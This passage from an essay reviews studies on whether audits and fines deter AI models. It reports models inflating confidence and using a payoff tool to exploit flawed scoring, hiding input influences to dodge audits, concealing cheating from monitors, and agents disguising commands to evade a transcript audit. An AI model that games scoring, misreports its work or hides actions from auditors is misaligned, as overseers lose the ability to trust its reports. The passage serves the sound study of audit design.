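Mentioning a small fine made these models less compliant, which simple deterrence theory can't explain. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres, where fining parents for collecting their children late made more of them late, apparently because they treated the fine as a price. Under the large fine, Gemini returned to 100% compliance. Other models, such as GPT-OSS-120B, obeyed the order whatever the fine. Each percentage comes from at most 25 runs, so small differences mean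 little.

Other details in the prompt affected compliance as much as the fine did. News that another company had paid a fine raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92%. With the neutral wording and small fine, no model complied more than 9% of the time when an employee mentioned an urgent deadline.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, tested whether models would hide things to avoid an audit. A model answered a question and then reported how much each part of the input had influenced its answer. The auditor could check only some parts, by changing them and seeing whether the answer changed. The model lost points when its report differed from the result.

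Auditing only the parts that a model calls important penalises honesty. The auditor's measurement is noisy, so even a truthful report loses some points on average when audited, while a model that calls everything unimportant is not audited and loses nothing. A simulated agent that always maximised its score hid 37% of the influences. When the auditor set aside 10% of the audits for parts chosen regardless of the report, about 98% of the agent's reports were truthful.

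Auditing the largest claims works for the contractors because they lie by inflating their claims, but it fails here because lying makes an audit less likely. An evaluator who can't tell whether a party would overstate or understate its claims should choose some audits at random.

Five real models followed the same incentives almost perfectly when they were given the expected score for each report. They chose the best report much less reliably when they had to work out the scores from a description of the audit rule.

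*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026; not the Zhou and colleagues of earlier sections) describes a third experiment, in which six agents competed for attention. Each agent reported its confidence, from 0 to 1, that it had found something relevant, and a coordinator selected the top two. When the agents learned that selection would benefit them, they raised their reported confidence by 0.218 on average, and 95.8% of the eligible agents crossed the cutoff for selection.

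Adding a score for accuracy reduced the inflation to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff. The score depended on the square of the error, so the penalty for a small exaggeration was too weak. Exaggerating by 0.1 brought a penalty of only 0.01 times the weight of the score, while crossing the cutoff brought the full benefit of selection.

Zhou and colleagues then gave the agents a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible report. Under the flawed scoring, 75.3% now crossed the cutoff, so the tool seems to have helped them exploit the scoring. Under two schemes that cancelled the benefit of being selected, only 2.1% and 0.8% crossed the cutoff.

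These schemes can work with few audits, but the rewards and penalties must be larger. If only 10% of reports are audited, payments on those reports must be ten times as large to keep the average the same. In the experiments, this made payments 15 to 30 times more variable than auditing everything. The theory assumes that agents care only about the average payment, but a small contractor that a single penalty could ruin would not. It also assumes that the coordinator knows every benefit the agents might get from selection.

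### Whether a model responds to audit odds as a firm does

The best argument for treating a model like a firm is the way models are trained. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a higher reward on average. If random audits make cheating earn less than honest work, training should push the model towards honest work, even if the model doesn't know about the audits. In that respect the threshold may describe a model in training better than it describes a firm, whose managers can misjudge the odds. The experiments with listed payoffs also show that some finished models can follow incentives very closely.

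But a model may respond to audits by hiding its cheating. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) shows mathematically that penalising only the cheating a monitor detects can favour concealed cheating, especially on tasks the model doubts it can solve. The paper suggests also rewarding honest reports that a task is impossible. Something similar happened without such training in the Hugging Face incident, where agents that wrongly expected an audit of their transcripts disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined.

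The argument against relying on deterrence is that a model in use has no money to lose and keeps no record of a punishment unless someone adds one to its instructions or memory. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents in which one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. That agent had been instructed to create conflict, and it treated a report against it as more conflict. The paper concludes that deterrence may depend more on the goals in an agent's instructions than on what happens to the agent, and that courts and regulators can still act on the organisations that run agents.

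That agent is an extreme case, since someone had told it to cause trouble. The purchasing experiment is stronger evidence because the models had ordinary instructions, yet the wording of the rule and a mention of a deadline could matter more than the expected fine. It seems safest to use the threshold for companies and contractors, to use it with care in training, and to audit a deployed model just as often even if its instructions contain a warning.

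None of these experiments varied only the stated odds of an audit. (In the purchasing experiment, the fine rose too.) An evaluator who wants to rely on such a warning could first test it by running the same tasks with stated audit odds of 1% and 50%, keeping the penalty the same. Detecting a fall in cheating from 10% to 5% would take about 430 runs at each level, and the result would apply only to that version of the model and that wording.
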